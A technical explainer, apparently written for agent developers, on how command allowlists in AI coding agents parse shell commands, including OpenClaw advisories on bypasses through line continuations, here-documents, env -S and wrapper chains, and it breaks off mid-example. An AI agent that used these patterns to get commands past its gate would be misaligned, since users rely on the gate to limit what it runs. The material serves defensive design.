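# Command allowlists for AI agents: keeping the checked command and the executed command the same

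## How an agent's shell command is checked and then run

A command allowlist is a list of programs, or patterns of commands, that an AI agent may run without asking a person first. An AI agent is a language model connected to software that acts on what the model writes. The software opens and edits files, calls web services and runs shell commands, which are the one-line typed instructions programmers use to search a project, run its tests or delete a directory. A shell command can do almost anything the machine's user can do, so agents usually check each one before running it, and the allowlist is often the main part of that check. The check typically fails when one piece of software reads a command and finds it harmless, but the software that runs the command reads the same text by different rules and interprets it differently.

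### From the model's text to a running program

A language model produces text and cannot start a program itself. The agent looks in that text for tool calls, which are structured messages that name a tool and supply its inputs. For a shell tool, the main input is a single string, such as `tr a b`. The standard utility `tr` copies its input to its output, replacing some characters with others. With these arguments, it replaces every `a` with `b`.

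The agent takes the command string from the tool call and passes it to its gate, the component that decides whether to run the command, ask a person, or refuse it. If the gate allows the command, the agent normally starts a shell, such as Bash, and passes it the same string. The shell interprets the string by splitting it into words, replacing variables with their values and wildcards with matching filenames, removing quotation marks, and determining which programs to start.

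The shell splits `tr a b` into three words, `tr`, `a` and `b`. This list, which starts with the program name, is called the argument vector, or argv. The shell then searches a series of directories for a file named `tr`, finds it at a path such as `/usr/bin/tr`, and has the operating system run it through the system call `execve`. That call takes the path of the program file, the argument vector, and the environment, which is a set of `NAME=value` settings that a process passes to the programs it starts.

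Spaces and quotation marks no longer separate anything at this stage. The text `tr 'a b' c`, for example, produces a vector of three elements, the second of which contains a space, whereas software that split the text at every space would count four pieces. The program that receives the words determines what they mean. tr interprets the second word as a set of characters, while rm would interpret it as a file to delete.

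### Allow, ask and deny

Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, describes a typical set of rules. An allow rule lets matching commands run without a prompt, an ask rule prompts the user for approval, and a deny rule blocks the command. Claude Code checks the deny rules first, then the ask rules, then the allow rules, and applies the first match, so a narrow allow rule cannot make an exception to a broad deny rule. When prompted, the user can approve the command once or, in many cases, tell Claude Code not to ask again, which adds an allow rule.

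The allowlist is one of several stages. Anthropic lists six for developers who build on the same software: hooks (the developer's own code, which can intervene early), deny rules, ask rules, the session's general permission mode, allow rules, and finally a function that decides any case still unresolved.

Claude Code, the program around the model, enforces all of these rules. Instructions to the model can change what it tries to do, but not what Claude Code permits. This matters because the user is not the only one who can instruct the model. An agent also reads a lot of text written by strangers, in the same stream as its user's requests. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in such text so that the model follows them. *ParseGap* (Li, 2026) names repository files, build logs and issue trackers as entry points for attacks on coding agents.

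*A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) identifies some less obvious sources of injected instructions. OpenClaw is an open-source agent, first published by Peter Steinberger in November 2025, that people direct through messaging apps such as Telegram and Slack. It runs on the user's own machine, where it can execute shell commands, and works with a language model of the user's choice. Four of its public security advisories concern text that OpenClaw copied into the model's input without treating it as a possible source of instructions. This text included descriptive data about Slack channels, headers from error logs, link names and folder names. Someone who could name a folder could therefore, in principle, give the model instructions.

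A command that results from an injection looks like any other to the gate, because the tool call has the right form and comes from the right place. As Suwansathit and colleagues point out, the policy engine has no information about the intent behind the call, so the gate has to decide from the command alone. An attacker may also be able to choose the exact spelling of that command. They can install a copy of the same agent, try thousands of forms against its gate, and plant one that the gate misreads, which a model would rarely produce by honest mistake.

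### One command, several readers

Li gives the usual design a formal definition. Leaving aside any limits that the gate places on the running process, the decision on a command string *s* is

decision(*s*) = rules(parse(*s*))

where *parse* is the gate's own parser, which turns the string into one or more commands, and *rules* returns allow, ask or deny. When the answer is allow, the agent passes *s* to a shell. It does not pass parse(*s*), which is what the rules approved, and the shell starts again from the raw characters. All eight production coding agents in Li's study work this way.

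Suppose that a policy permits only tr, and that the model proposes three commands in turn.

| Command text | First word | Argument vector the shell starts | What runs in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| `tr a b` | tr | tr, a, b | tr, a, b |
| `env tr a b` | env | env, tr, a, b | tr, a, b |
| `env FOO=bar tr a b` | env | env, FOO=bar, tr, a, b | tr, a, b, with FOO=bar in its environment |

With `tr a b` there is nothing to disagree about. The gate finds tr, the shell starts tr, and tr replaces characters.

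The second command uses env, a standard program that starts another program, optionally with a changed environment. Programs that start a program named in their own arguments are called wrappers, and there are several kinds. The shell treats env like any other program. It starts env with a vector of four words, and env then calls execve with the last three. A gate that checks only the first word correctly identifies env as the program the shell starts, and env is not on the list. A gate that handles env may skip over it and correctly identify tr as the program env starts, and tr is on the list.

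In the third command, env adds `FOO=bar` to the environment and starts tr with the same three words as before. A gate that strips away env and its setting checks only `tr a b`. If the agent then runs the original string, tr runs in an environment that the gate did not check. This is harmless here because tr doesn't use FOO, but the gate would need that information to ignore the variable safely. Setting PATH instead would change where env looks for tr, and so could change which file runs.

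The disagreement here comes from env rather than the shell's grammar. The gate and the shell can split `env FOO=bar tr a b` into the same five words, but env then interprets those words by its own rules, which determine what runs. Perfectly copying Bash's rules for splitting text would therefore not be enough.

Parity means that the command the gate checks is the command that runs. It is separate from whether the policy is sensible, so a gate can have perfect parity and still let an agent delete a home directory if somebody put rm on the list. But without parity, even a carefully written list is not a reliable guide to what the agent can do. The GitHub Advisory Database's *OpenClaw has exec allowlist/safeBins policy-runtime mismatch via env -S wrapper interpretation* (2026) describes a defect in which the gate checked a command with its wrapper removed, while the agent could still run the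 original with the wrapper in place. According to the advisory, the February 2026 fix made approvals "fail closed and enforce analysis/runtime parity".

A gate fails closed if it refuses a command, or asks a person, whenever it cannot establish what the command will do. For instance, if Claude Code can make sense of only part of a command, it prompts the user and does not assume that the command merely reads files. It also always prompts for approval of commands longer than 10,000 characters, which exceed what its analysis can handle. According to *Exec approvals*, a page of OpenClaw's documentation, OpenClaw blocks a command that needs a person's approval when nobody is there to give it, unless the owner has chosen otherwise.

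The rule exists because a harmful command runs if the gate mistakes it for a harmless one, whereas mistaking a harmless command for a doubtful one only means that somebody has to answer a question. Still, questions interrupt people and stall an agent that is working unattended, and a person who sees too many of them may stop reading them.

Failing closed also depends on the gate detecting when it can't reliably parse a command. If the parser reports an error, the gate can block the command. But when the parser misreads a command without reporting an error, the result looks normal and matches the rules, so the gate allows the command. Most of the difficulty in building a command gate is getting the parser to report an error in these cases.

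### An older kind of fault

Security engineers knew this problem long before language models could call tools. The Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of software weaknesses, has had an entry for it since 2006. MITRE's *CWE-436*, "interpretation conflict", covers cases in which one product handles an input differently from another and acts incorrectly because it relies on a wrong assumption about the other. It belongs to a broader category for faulty interaction between components that each behave correctly. The env example fits this category because the gate, the shell and env can all work as intended. MITRE notes that the weakness usually appears in proxies, firewalls, anti-virus programs and other intermediaries that allow or block traffic based on the expected behaviour of the client or server. A command gate is the same type of intermediary, and the OpenClaw advisory on env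 carries the CWE-436 label.

Ptacek and Newsham's *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service* (1998) showed that a network intrusion detection system watching passing packets cannot accurately predict how the receiving machine will interpret them. All four popular products they tested were open to attacks that exploit differences between the two interpretations. In HTTP request smuggling, a proxy and the web server behind it use different rules to decide where one request ends and the next begins, so a request the proxy never examined can reach the server inside one that it allowed through.

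Unlike those network monitors, a command gate can be designed to fail closed. The monitors stood beside the traffic, and Ptacek and Newsham called them inherently "fail-open" because packets kept flowing when a monitor stopped working. A gate stands in the path of the command, so the command can be held until the gate approves it.

### How many cases there are, and why so many come from OpenClaw

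Li counted 171 public advisories from July 2025 through October 2026 about ways to bypass an agent's approval of shell commands. Of these, 58 concern ten mainstream products, including Claude Code, Cursor, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. The other 113, about two thirds, concern OpenClaw.

Suwansathit and colleagues took all 470 advisories filed against OpenClaw between January 31 and April 15, 2026, whatever the kind of defect, and sorted them by the part of the system at fault. They put 77, or 16.4 percent, in the component that applies the command policy. This component checks the text of a command against the allowlist, looks up earlier approvals, and passes the command on for execution. Only two parts had more advisories: the central server through which OpenClaw's components communicate (121) and the adapters for messaging platforms (119). The 77 and Li's 113 cover different periods and use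 different definitions, so the difference between them does not measure how fast new defects appeared.

The counts also don't show that OpenClaw's gate is worse than the others. An advisory exists because somebody looked for a defect, found it and published it, and an unusual number of people were looking at OpenClaw. The project collected more than 200,000 GitHub stars within weeks of its relaunch under that name in January 2026, when, according to Suwansathit and colleagues, it had no mature process for handling security reports. A coordinated audit produced 73 advisories by February 16. Another 150 followed in the remaining twelve days of the month, while the developers were still merging fixes for the first batch, and 247 more had arrived by the middle of April. The code is also open, so anyone can read the gate and see exactly which lines a repair changed, whereas defects that a company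 quietly fixes in a closed product don't enter the count.

There are also more advisories than underlying mistakes. Suwansathit and colleagues trace the cluster in the command-policy component largely to one assumption, that software can tell what a command is by analysing its text, and they describe many separate bypasses that resulted from it. Fixing one bypass left the assumption in place, so the next researcher could exploit it in a different way.

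Many OpenClaw users may never have had the allowlist check turned on. According to OpenClaw's current documentation, commands that run directly on the user's machine default to a mode named "full", which requires no allowlist match and shows no ordinary prompts. Owners have to turn the allowlist on themselves, so a mismatch between the checked command and the executed command affects those who did so and rely on the list to limit what their agent can run.

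## Splitting a shell command line into separate commands

A single line of shell text can start many programs, and a gate has to find all of them before it can compare them with the allowlist. Suppose that a line contains the commands *c*₁ to *c*ₙ, and that the policy ranks its answers by strictness, with allow lowest, then ask, then deny. The decision on the line is the strictest decision on any of its commands:

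decision(line) = max(decision(*c*₁), ..., decision(*c*ₙ))

Dropping a command from the list can lower this maximum but never raise it, so a parser that misses a command can turn a refusal into permission. Reporting an extra command that the shell will never run can only cause an unnecessary question or refusal.

### What the shell does, and what a gate can know beforehand

POSIX, the standard for Unix-like systems, sets out the order in which a shell processes its input (The Open Group, 2024). The shell breaks the input into words and operators, groups these into commands, expands the words of each command, opens any files named in redirections, and then runs the command. A gate that reads the text without running anything can repeat the first two steps. The later steps depend on the state of the machine when the command runs, including variables, files and the output of other programs.

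Operators separate one command from the next. `&&` runs the next command only if the previous one succeeded, `||` runs it only if the previous one failed, and `;` runs it either way. `&` runs a command in the background while the shell continues. A pipe (`|`) starts the commands on both sides and feeds the output of the left one into the right one. A gate can find these operators in the text, but it can't determine whether the tests will pass in `npm test && git push`, so it has to treat the push as possible.

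An operator inside quotation marks does not separate commands. `echo 'a && b'` is one command that prints `a && b`, while `echo a && b` is two commands. Single quotes make every character between them literal. Double quotes do the same, except that the dollar sign, the backquote and, before certain characters, the backslash keep their special meanings. These rules depend only on the text, so a gate can in principle follow them exactly.

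The dollar sign matters most because it can introduce command substitution. The shell runs any commands inside `$(...)` or backquotes and replaces the expression with their output, even within double quotes. A gate can parse the inner text as another command line and do the same for any nested substitutions. But it can't determine the output in advance, and that output may become an argument of the outer command or even its name. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-28470* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, OpenClaw's gate missed substitutions inside double quotes before version 2026.2.2, so a permitted command could contain a forbidden one inside the quotes.

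Some substitutions are also hard to recognise. The characters `$((` can begin either arithmetic or a command substitution that contains a group of commands in parentheses. The shell first tries to parse the whole expression as arithmetic and treats it as a command substitution only if that fails, so a gate that classifies the expression from those three characters alone will sometimes misclassify it.

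The text of a command shows a variable's name but not necessarily its value. Outside double quotes, the shell normally splits the value at spaces, tabs and newlines, so one word can become several words or none. It then replaces wildcards such as `*` with the names of matching files. POSIX shells determine the command name only after expanding the first word, so a gate that checks `$TOOL build` may be unable to tell which program will run. However, the shell looks for operators before it expands variables, so a semicolon inside a variable's value doesn't start a new command unless a second shell parses the result.

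GitLab's *GHSA-xvhf-x56f-2hpp* (2026), an advisory from February, describes a gate that checked words before the shell expanded them. OpenClaw lets a short list of "safe bins", programs such as `head` and `tail`, run without an allowlist entry as long as they process only the text piped into them. The gate checked that their arguments named no files, but a shell then expanded `*` or a path beginning with `$HOME` into real filenames, and the programs could read those files. According to its current documentation, OpenClaw now forces these arguments to stay literal when the program runs. But in July, GitLab's *GHSA-mhq8-78pj-5j79* (2026) reported a similar gap on paired machines that run commands for OpenClaw, where a value that looked like one harmless argument could expand into several words, including a filename.

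Redirection affects files without changing the program's arguments. In `echo hello > notes.txt`, the shell creates or empties `notes.txt`, connects echo's output to it, and starts echo with the single argument `hello`. The line `> notes.txt` also creates or empties the file but starts no program, so a gate that looks only for program names would find nothing to check. Quoting determines whether `>` is a redirection. In The Open Group's examples, `echo \2>a` writes the character 2 into a file named `a`, while `echo 2\>a` prints `2>a` and opens no file. A gate can find a redirection by applying the quoting rules, and it can read the target's name if the name contains nothing to expand.

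A backslash at the end of a line joins that line to the next. The shell removes the backslash and the newline before it splits the input into words, and puts no space in their place, so `git sta\` followed by `tus` on the next line becomes `git status`. The same happens inside double quotes, but not inside single quotes.

In a multi-line script, a POSIX shell runs each complete command before it splits the next one into words. An earlier command can therefore define an alias, which replaces a word in a later command with other text. A gate that parses the whole script in advance has to account for this or refuse multi-line scripts.

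### Two policies applied to the same lines

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, splits only simple shell scripts into separate commands. OpenAI's *Rules* describes how Codex compares the start of a command's argument vector with patterns such as `git add` to decide whether the command may run outside the sandbox. Each rule specifies one of three decisions: allow, prompt or forbidden. For a shell script, the argument vector contains `bash`, `-lc` and the full text of the script. Codex splits the text only if it is a linear chain of commands made of plain words and joined by `&&`, `||`, `;` or `|`. It uses the parsing library tree-sitter to divide the chain into separate argument vectors, checks each against the rules, and applies the strictest result.

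Codex doesn't split a script that contains a redirection, a substitution, a variable, a wildcard or a control structure such as a loop. Instead, it applies the rules to the original three-word vector, which starts with `bash`.

Claude Code splits commands at the four operators that Codex accepts, and also at `&`, newlines and `|&`, a pipe that also carries error messages. Every part of a compound command must qualify for permission, either by matching an allow rule or because Claude Code recognises it as read-only. A deny or ask rule takes effect if any part matches, including a command inside a substitution, a group in parentheses or the body of a loop. For example, an ask rule for `git clean` causes a prompt for `echo "$(git clean -f)"`.

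Suppose that the user of each agent has allowed `git add` and written no other rules. The model proposes an example from OpenAI's documentation:

```sh
git add . && rm -rf /
```

The second half tells the machine to delete everything in the file system. Codex splits the line into `git add .` and `rm -rf /`. The allow rule covers only the first command, so Codex doesn't automatically let the line run outside the sandbox. Claude Code splits the line at the same place, finds no permission for `rm`, and, in its ordinary Manual mode, asks the user. If the user had also written a rule against `rm`, both agents would refuse the line.

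Now the model proposes a line that adds files to the repository and saves a list of them:

```sh
git add -v . > added.txt
```

Codex finds a redirection, so it does not split the script. The vector now starts with `bash`, so the rule for `git add` no longer matches and the line gets no automatic permission to run outside the sandbox. Claude Code accepts the `git add` part and separately checks `added.txt` as if the model were editing it directly. If an Edit rule allows the file, the line can run without a prompt. If a deny rule covers the file, the line is blocked. With neither rule, the write normally needs approval in Manual mode, like any other file edit.

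The Codex verdict is more cautious about granting permission, but when a script is left whole, a rule that forbids `rm` doesn't match it, because the vector starts with `bash`. Only other restrictions, if there are any, can then block an `rm` inside the script. Allowing the prefix `bash -lc` to stop the prompts would also be a serious mistake, since that prefix matches every script that Codex declines to split.

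Claude Code's parser has other limits besides the 10,000-character one. Claude Code treats a command that ends in `&&`, such as `npm test &&`, as unparseable, so an allow rule for `npm` doesn't approve it. It requires approval for a redirection if the target contains a wildcard or begins with `~` (the home directory). It also requires approval when an earlier `cd` in the same command makes it unclear which directory the target is in.

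### The line-continuation defect in OpenClaw

OpenClaw's gate misread one use of the backslash and newline until version 2026.2.22. Suwansathit and colleagues give an example of the pattern, shown here with the line break in place:

```sh
echo "ok $\
(id -u)"
```

Suppose the allowlist contains `echo` but not `id`, a program that prints the user's identification number. OpenClaw's parser included the newline in its list of characters that a backslash can escape inside double quotes, so it treated the backslash and newline as an escaped character. Because that character stood between the dollar sign and the parenthesis, the parser did not detect the start of a substitution. It found one command, `echo`, with a text argument, and `echo` was on the allowlist.

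The shell removes the backslash and newline first, which brings `$` and `(` together. It then runs `id -u` and passes its output to `echo` as part of the text. `id -u` is harmless, but any other command could be used instead.

This mistake is understandable because POSIX lists the newline among the characters before which a backslash keeps its special meaning in double quotes. A backslash makes a dollar sign literal, but when a backslash precedes a newline, the shell removes both. A parser that applies one rule to the whole list will therefore handle the newline incorrectly.

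cvelogic's *OpenClaw's system.run allowlist bypass via shell line-continuation command substitution* (2026) rates the defect as medium severity. It affected owners who had turned on the allowlist and set OpenClaw to ask only about commands that weren't on it, or not to ask at all. Until they could upgrade, owners could require approval for every command or disable command execution.

The developers removed the newline and the carriage return from the parser's list of escapes. They also added a check that reports the whole analysis as failed if it finds a line continuation. In its changelog, OpenClaw describes this as failing closed and adds that commands run through a shell wrapper now require approval in allowlist mode.

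OpenClaw could instead have joined the lines as the shell does and then analysed the result. The parser would have had to remove each backslash-newline pair in unquoted text and double quotes, keep it in single quotes, and detect when an earlier backslash had escaped the one in the pair. A mistake in any of these cases could again have produced a normal-looking analysis of the wrong command. The check OpenClaw added only has to detect the pair and stop. It causes some unnecessary prompts, because people often use line continuations to make long commands readable.

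### A fuller parser or a smaller accepted language

OpenClaw later reopened a problem under pressure to accept more syntax. A here-document is a block of text, written in the lines after a command, that the shell feeds to that command as input. OpenClaw's *fix(exec): allow heredoc operator (&lt;&lt;) in allowlist security mode (#13811)* changed the gate to accept these blocks. The shell expands variables and runs command substitutions inside a here-document unless the writer quotes the marker that ends it. Corgea's *OpenClaw's exec allowlist analysis rejects shell expansion in unquoted heredocs* describes how such a block could make a command look safer than it was. Version 2026.4.22 tracked the contents of here-documents and rejected expansions there. It also rejected line continuations (a backslash followed by a newline) that could disguise those expansions, which was the second time the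 developers had to deal with that sequence.

OpenClaw's parser made the opposite error with comments. It could analyse commands written after an unquoted `#` at the start of a word, where the shell ignores the rest of the line. These extra commands could only make a single decision stricter. But GitLab reports that when a person chose "always allow", OpenClaw could save a command from the comment as trusted, although the shell had never run it. The developers fixed this on March 7, 2026, by making the parser stop at comments. Extra commands are therefore harmless only while the gate uses them to restrict a command and not to create new permissions.

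These defects are a reason to approve only a small subset of shell syntax automatically. Each construct that a gate accepts adds shell rules that the parser must reproduce, and some constructs depend on values that no parser can know in advance. OpenClaw now rejects command substitution and most redirections in allowlist mode, although it still accepts chains in which every command is on the list. Repeated repairs to its fuller parser left further gaps, but the evidence comes from this one heavily examined product, so it can't show how many defects Codex's smaller subset avoids.

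Many ordinary commands fall outside a small language because programmers often use redirections and wildcards. This can be less of a problem for Codex because its rules concern only commands that run outside the sandbox. An agent with no sandbox has to ask the user about these commands, refuse them or accept more risk.

A gate can use a fuller parser to search as much of the text as possible for forbidden commands, and grant automatic permission only when the text fits a small language that the gate fully understands. Claude Code already treats variable assignments in roughly this way. A deny rule for `rm` matches `FOO=bar rm -rf tmp/` whatever the variable is, while an allow rule ignores an assignment only if the variable is on a built-in list of safe ones. If the search misses a forbidden command, the text still has to qualify for automatic permission. This protection disappears if the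 user has allowed the shell itself, or everything the agent might run.

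## Finding the real command behind env, sudo and other wrappers

After a gate splits a line into separate commands, it has an argument vector for each one. The first word usually names the program that does the work, but in `timeout 30 npm test` it names a wrapper. To find the program that finally runs, the gate has to remove the wrappers from the front of the vector, which is known as unwrapping.

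The gate also has to check how the inner program will run. A program's effects depend on its arguments, the file its name refers to, its environment variables, its working directory and the user account it runs under. Some wrappers exist to change these, so an allowlist entry for the inner program can safely cover the wrapped command only if the wrapper doesn't change anything the entry relies on.

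### What each kind of wrapper changes

| Kind of wrapper | Examples | Difference from running the inner command directly |
|---|---|---|
| Transparent | `nice`, `nohup`, `stdbuf`, `timeout` | Priority, response to a closed terminal, output buffering or running time |
| Environment-changing | `env FOO=bar`, `env -u`, `env -i` | Environment variables and, through PATH, possibly the program file |
| Re-splitting | `env -S` | The words of the command |
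| Authority-changing | `sudo`, `doas` | User account, environment and possibly the program file |
| Shell wrapper | `sh -c`, `bash -lc` | A second shell interprets a string as a new command line |
| Argument-building | `xargs`, `find -exec` | The wrapper adds arguments that aren't in the command text |
| Environment runner | `npx`, `docker exec` | Where the program comes from, and sometimes which file system it acts on |

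A program can appear in several rows because its options determine what it does. `env` with no options or assignments only starts the inner program, so it is transparent too.

The terms "transparent" and "semantic" come from the code of OpenClaw's gate. *fix(security): harden exec wrapper allowlist execution parity*, OpenClaw's February 2026 repair for `env -S`, lists `nice`, `nohup`, `stdbuf` and `timeout` as transparent, so an allowlist entry for the inner program also covers the wrapped command. A semantic wrapper changes what the inner command is or how it behaves. The distinction is a policy judgement. For example, `timeout` can stop a program halfway through writing a file, but it can only cut short something the user has already allowed.

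`env` is harder to handle. GNU's *env* manual page describes the version found on most Linux systems. Options come first, then any `NAME=value` settings, and the first word after those without an equals sign names the program. `env` applies a new PATH before it searches for that program. `-i` starts the program with an empty environment, `-u` removes one variable, and `-C`, listed in Arch Linux's *ENV(1)*, changes the working directory.

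Many programs treat `--` as the end of their options, but `env` still accepts variable assignments after it, so a gate can't assume that the next word is the inner program. In GNU's example `env -- prog= true`, `env` sets an empty variable named `prog` and runs `true`. If the command names no program, `env` prints the whole environment, which on a developer's machine may include passwords and access keys. A gate therefore shouldn't treat a lone `env` as harmless.

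### Why `env -S` needs a parser of its own

The `-S` option splits one string into several words. It exists mainly for the first line of a script, where the author names the program that should run the script. Most operating systems treat everything after the first space on that line as a single argument, so `env` has to split the text itself. GNU also shows how to use the option at a command prompt:

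```sh
env -S'perl -T -w' hello.pl
```

In `env -S 'perl -T -w' hello.pl`, `env` splits the quoted string into `perl`, `-T` and `-w`, adds `hello.pl`, and starts Perl with those arguments. A gate that treats `-S` as an ordinary option with a value would skip the string and identify `hello.pl` as the program instead of `perl`.

The gate's shell parser wouldn't reliably split the string correctly, because `env` has its own splitting rules. Outside quotes, `\_` separates two arguments, but inside double quotes it produces a space. `\c` makes `env` ignore the rest of the string. `env` replaces `${USER}` with the variable's value but rejects `$USER`, which a shell would accept. The string can also contain more `env` options and assignments, so the gate would have to parse the result as an `env` command again.

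OpenClaw used to approve one reading of an `env -S` command and run another, so it now blocks `env -S` in allowlist mode. The block should cause few unnecessary prompts, because scripts use `-S` on their first line, which the gate doesn't parse as part of the command.

### Shells, argument builders and environment runners

A shell wrapper such as `bash -lc 'npm test'` starts a shell with a string of code. The gate has to parse that string as a new command line, with all the difficulties of quoting, substitution and redirection. The program name may not even be in the string. GNU gives this example for running a program whose name contains an equals sign:

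```sh
env sh -c 'exec "$@"' sh prog= true
```

Here `"$@"` expands to all the words after the string except the first, so the shell runs a program named `prog=` with the argument `true`. A gate that examined only the quoted code could not identify which program would run.

`xargs` and `find -exec` build part of a command while they run. `xargs` reads words from its input and adds them to the command given in its arguments. In `git ls-files | xargs grep pattern`, the gate can find `grep` and `pattern`, but the file names come from the output of `git`. `find -exec` runs a command on files that match a search. In both cases, the gate may be able to identify the program but not all of its arguments, and the program could parse a file name that begins with a hyphen as an option.

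Environment runners start a command in a particular development setup. `npx` runs a command from a JavaScript package, which it may have to download first. `docker exec` runs a command inside a container, a separate environment with its own files. For example, `docker exec web ls /data` runs the copy of `ls` in the container named `web` to list that container's `/data` directory. A user who allowed `ls` on their own machine hasn't necessarily allowed running the container's copy or listing its files.

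### Why the same words under `sudo` are a different action

`sudo` runs a command as another user, normally root, the administrator account that can override almost all file permissions. Miller's *sudo(8)* (2025) gives this example for listing a directory that the user can't read:

```sh
sudo ls /usr/local/protected
```

If a user's account can't read a directory, `ls` fails but `sudo ls` prints the contents. `ls` receives the same arguments either way, so a gate that strips `sudo` and checks only the remaining words would treat permission to list the user's own files as permission to list everyone's. The same mistake with `rm` could let an agent delete system files that the user's account has no permission to delete.

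`sudo` can also change the environment. Under its default policy, described in *sudoers(5)*, the `env_reset` setting gives the command a new, minimal environment and sets variables such as HOME and USER for the target user. A program that reads its settings from the home directory may then load root's settings. `sudo` keeps the user's PATH only if the policy permits it, and otherwise uses a default value. An administrator can set `secure_path`, which is off by default, to replace the user's PATH with a fixed list of directories. `rg` and `sudo rg` may therefore run different executable files.

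The command text doesn't show any of these settings. They are in a configuration file that ordinary users usually can't read, and they vary between machines. In sudo-rs, a Rust rewrite of `sudo`, administrators can't turn off the environment reset, according to Debian's *sudoers.5.man*. A gate therefore can't determine the inner program's environment by copying the current one and applying the changes in the command.

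A `sudo` command can also set the target user with `-u`, the working directory with `-D` and environment variables with `VAR=value`, according to *sudo(8)*. With `-s` or `-i`, `sudo` passes the command to a shell through `-c`, so it also acts as a shell wrapper. It first escapes most special characters with a backslash, but not dollar signs. The shell that `sudo` starts can therefore expand a variable that the first shell treated as literal text.

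The `sudo` password prompt isn't a reliable second check. By default, a user who has entered their password can run `sudo` again from the same terminal for five minutes without another prompt, so an agent working in that terminal might not trigger one.

A gate should require separate permission for `sudo ls`, even if the user has already allowed `ls`. The same applies to `doas`, a smaller alternative to `sudo` from the OpenBSD operating system.

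### The unwrapping loop

Wrappers can contain other wrappers, so the gate has to keep unwrapping until it reaches an ordinary program or something it can't safely unwrap. The following pseudocode is a cautious version of this loop. `BLOCK` means that the gate withholds automatic approval and either asks a person or refuses the command.

```text
find_command(argv):
    repeat LIMIT times:
        name = program name in argv[0]

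        if name is a shell:
            return SHELL(argv)
        if name is not a known wrapper:
            return COMMAND(argv)
        if name is neither transparent nor env:
            return BLOCK

        i = 1
        while argv[i] exists and starts with "-":
            n = words_used(name, argv[i])
            if n is unknown:
                return BLOCK
            i = i + n

        i = i + operands_before_command(name)
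        if argv[i] does not exist:
            return BLOCK
        if name is env and argv[i] contains "=":
            return BLOCK

        argv = argv from position i onward

    return BLOCK
```

If the result is `COMMAND`, the gate compares the remaining vector with the allowlist. If the result is `SHELL`, the gate parses the code string, or blocks the command if the gate doesn't support that use of the shell. The loop has no safe options defined for `env`, so it unwraps `env tr a b` but blocks `env -i tr a b` and `env FOO=bar tr a b`.

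`words_used` returns the number of words an option takes up. For `timeout`, `-v` takes up one word and `-k 5` takes up two. An option with an attached value, such as `-k5` or `--kill-after=5`, takes up one. `operands_before_command` returns one for `timeout`, whose time limit comes between its options and the inner command, and zero for `nice` and `env`.

Suppose that the allowlist contains `rg`, a program that searches files for text, and the model proposes this command:

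```sh
timeout -k 5 30 nice -n 10 rg needle
```

According to GNU's *timeout*, `-k` takes a duration. After sending its first signal to stop the program, `timeout` waits that long, then kills it. The next table compares the correct reading with that of a gate that treats `-k` as taking no value.

| Word | Correct reading | Reading if `-k` takes no value |
|---|---|---|
| `timeout` | Wrapper | Wrapper |
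| `-k` | Option with a value | Option without a value |
| `5` | Value of `-k`: 5 seconds | Time limit: 5 seconds |
| `30` | Time limit: 30 seconds | Program to run |
| `nice` | Next wrapper | Argument of `30` |
| `-n` | Option with a value | Argument of `30` |
| `10` | Value of `-n`: adjust priority by 10 | Argument of `30` |
| `rg` | Program to run | Argument of `30` |
| `needle` | Argument of `rg` | Argument of `30` |

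With the correct table of options, the first round removes the first four words and leaves `nice -n 10 rg needle`. The second round removes `nice -n 10`. In the third round, the loop returns `rg needle` because `rg` isn't a wrapper, and this matches the allowlist.

With the wrong table, the loop stops after one wrapper and returns a program named `30`. Since `30` is unlikely to be on the allowlist, the mistake causes only an unnecessary question or refusal. Checking that the time limit is a number wouldn't catch this mistake, because `5` is a valid time limit.

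The opposite mistake can be dangerous. Suppose a gate wrongly treats `-v`, which makes `timeout` report the signals it sends, as an option that takes a value. In `timeout -v 30 touch tr`, the gate would read `30` as the value, `touch` as the time limit and `tr` as the program. If `tr` were on the allowlist, the gate would approve the command, but `timeout` would run `touch`, which would create a file named `tr`. The gate could catch this mistake by checking that the time limit is a valid duration, which `touch` isn't.

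The loop also has to stop looking for a wrapper's options where they end. GNU `timeout` options must come before the time limit, so in `timeout 30 nice -n 10 rg needle`, the `-n` belongs to `nice`. A gate that searched the whole argument vector for `timeout` options would misread it.

### Keeping the table of options correct

The loop depends on a table of options, which can become outdated or differ from what the installed program accepts. OpenClaw's February code lists `--foreground` and `--preserve-status` as `timeout` options that take no value, but omits the short forms `-f` and `-p`, which GNU now documents. Blocking unknown options makes `timeout -p 30 rg needle` less convenient to run, but if the gate guesses how many words an unfamiliar option uses, it could approve the wrong program.

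Even one operating system can have different versions of the same wrapper. Ubuntu documents a version of `env` with an `-f` option that reads environment variables from a file. GNU's manual doesn't describe this option. If a gate skipped `-f` and the file path, it would find the correct program but miss every variable in the file.

Some options take an argument only in some uses. In *sudo(8)*, `-h` on its own prints a help message, while `-h host` requests that the command run on another machine. To find the command inside a `sudo` call, a gate would need to check the syntax around the option as well as the option letter.

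The table of wrappers can be incomplete too. The loop treats an unknown wrapper as an ordinary program, so the command normally fails the allowlist check. But if the user has allowed the wrapper, that entry can allow any program the wrapper starts. OSV's *GHSA-6pfc-6m7w-m8fx* (2026), for example, describes how OpenClaw saved `script` as trusted without recognising it as a wrapper. Some programs that aren't mainly wrappers can also start others through certain options, so arguments still need checking.

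### Two defects in OpenClaw's unwrapping

Before version 2026.2.22, OpenClaw's gate could check the wrapper instead of the program it started. OSV's *OpenClaw's exec allowlist wrapper analysis did not unwrap env/shell dispatch chains* (2026) describes commands of the form `env bash -lc ...`. If `env` was on the allowlist, the gate could approve the whole command. `env` then started Bash, which could run commands that weren't on the list.

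`env` can start any program the user can run, so approving it by name effectively approved all of those programs. The allowlist entry may have looked harmless to someone who used `env` only to set variables. The fix made the gate check the command inside chains of `env` and shells. GitLab's *GHSA-jj82-76v6-933r* (2026) rates the defect medium severity, while the OSV record rates it high.

OpenClaw then changed which uses of `env` it would unwrap. Before version 2026.2.23, its tests checked that `env FOO=bar /usr/bin/printf ok` resolved to `printf`, ignoring the assignment. In the February repair, the developers changed the expected program to `env` and blocked automatic approval. They made the same change for `env -u HOME`, the joined form `-uHOME`, and an assignment inside two nested uses of `env`.

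In that release, the gate still mishandled long chains of wrappers. OpenClaw limited how many wrappers the loop would remove. When it reached the limit, the loop returned the rest of the vector and marked it as not blocked, even if the next word was another wrapper.

To illustrate, suppose that the limit is two and the allowlist contains `env`, and consider this command:

```sh
env env env sh -c 'id -u'
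```

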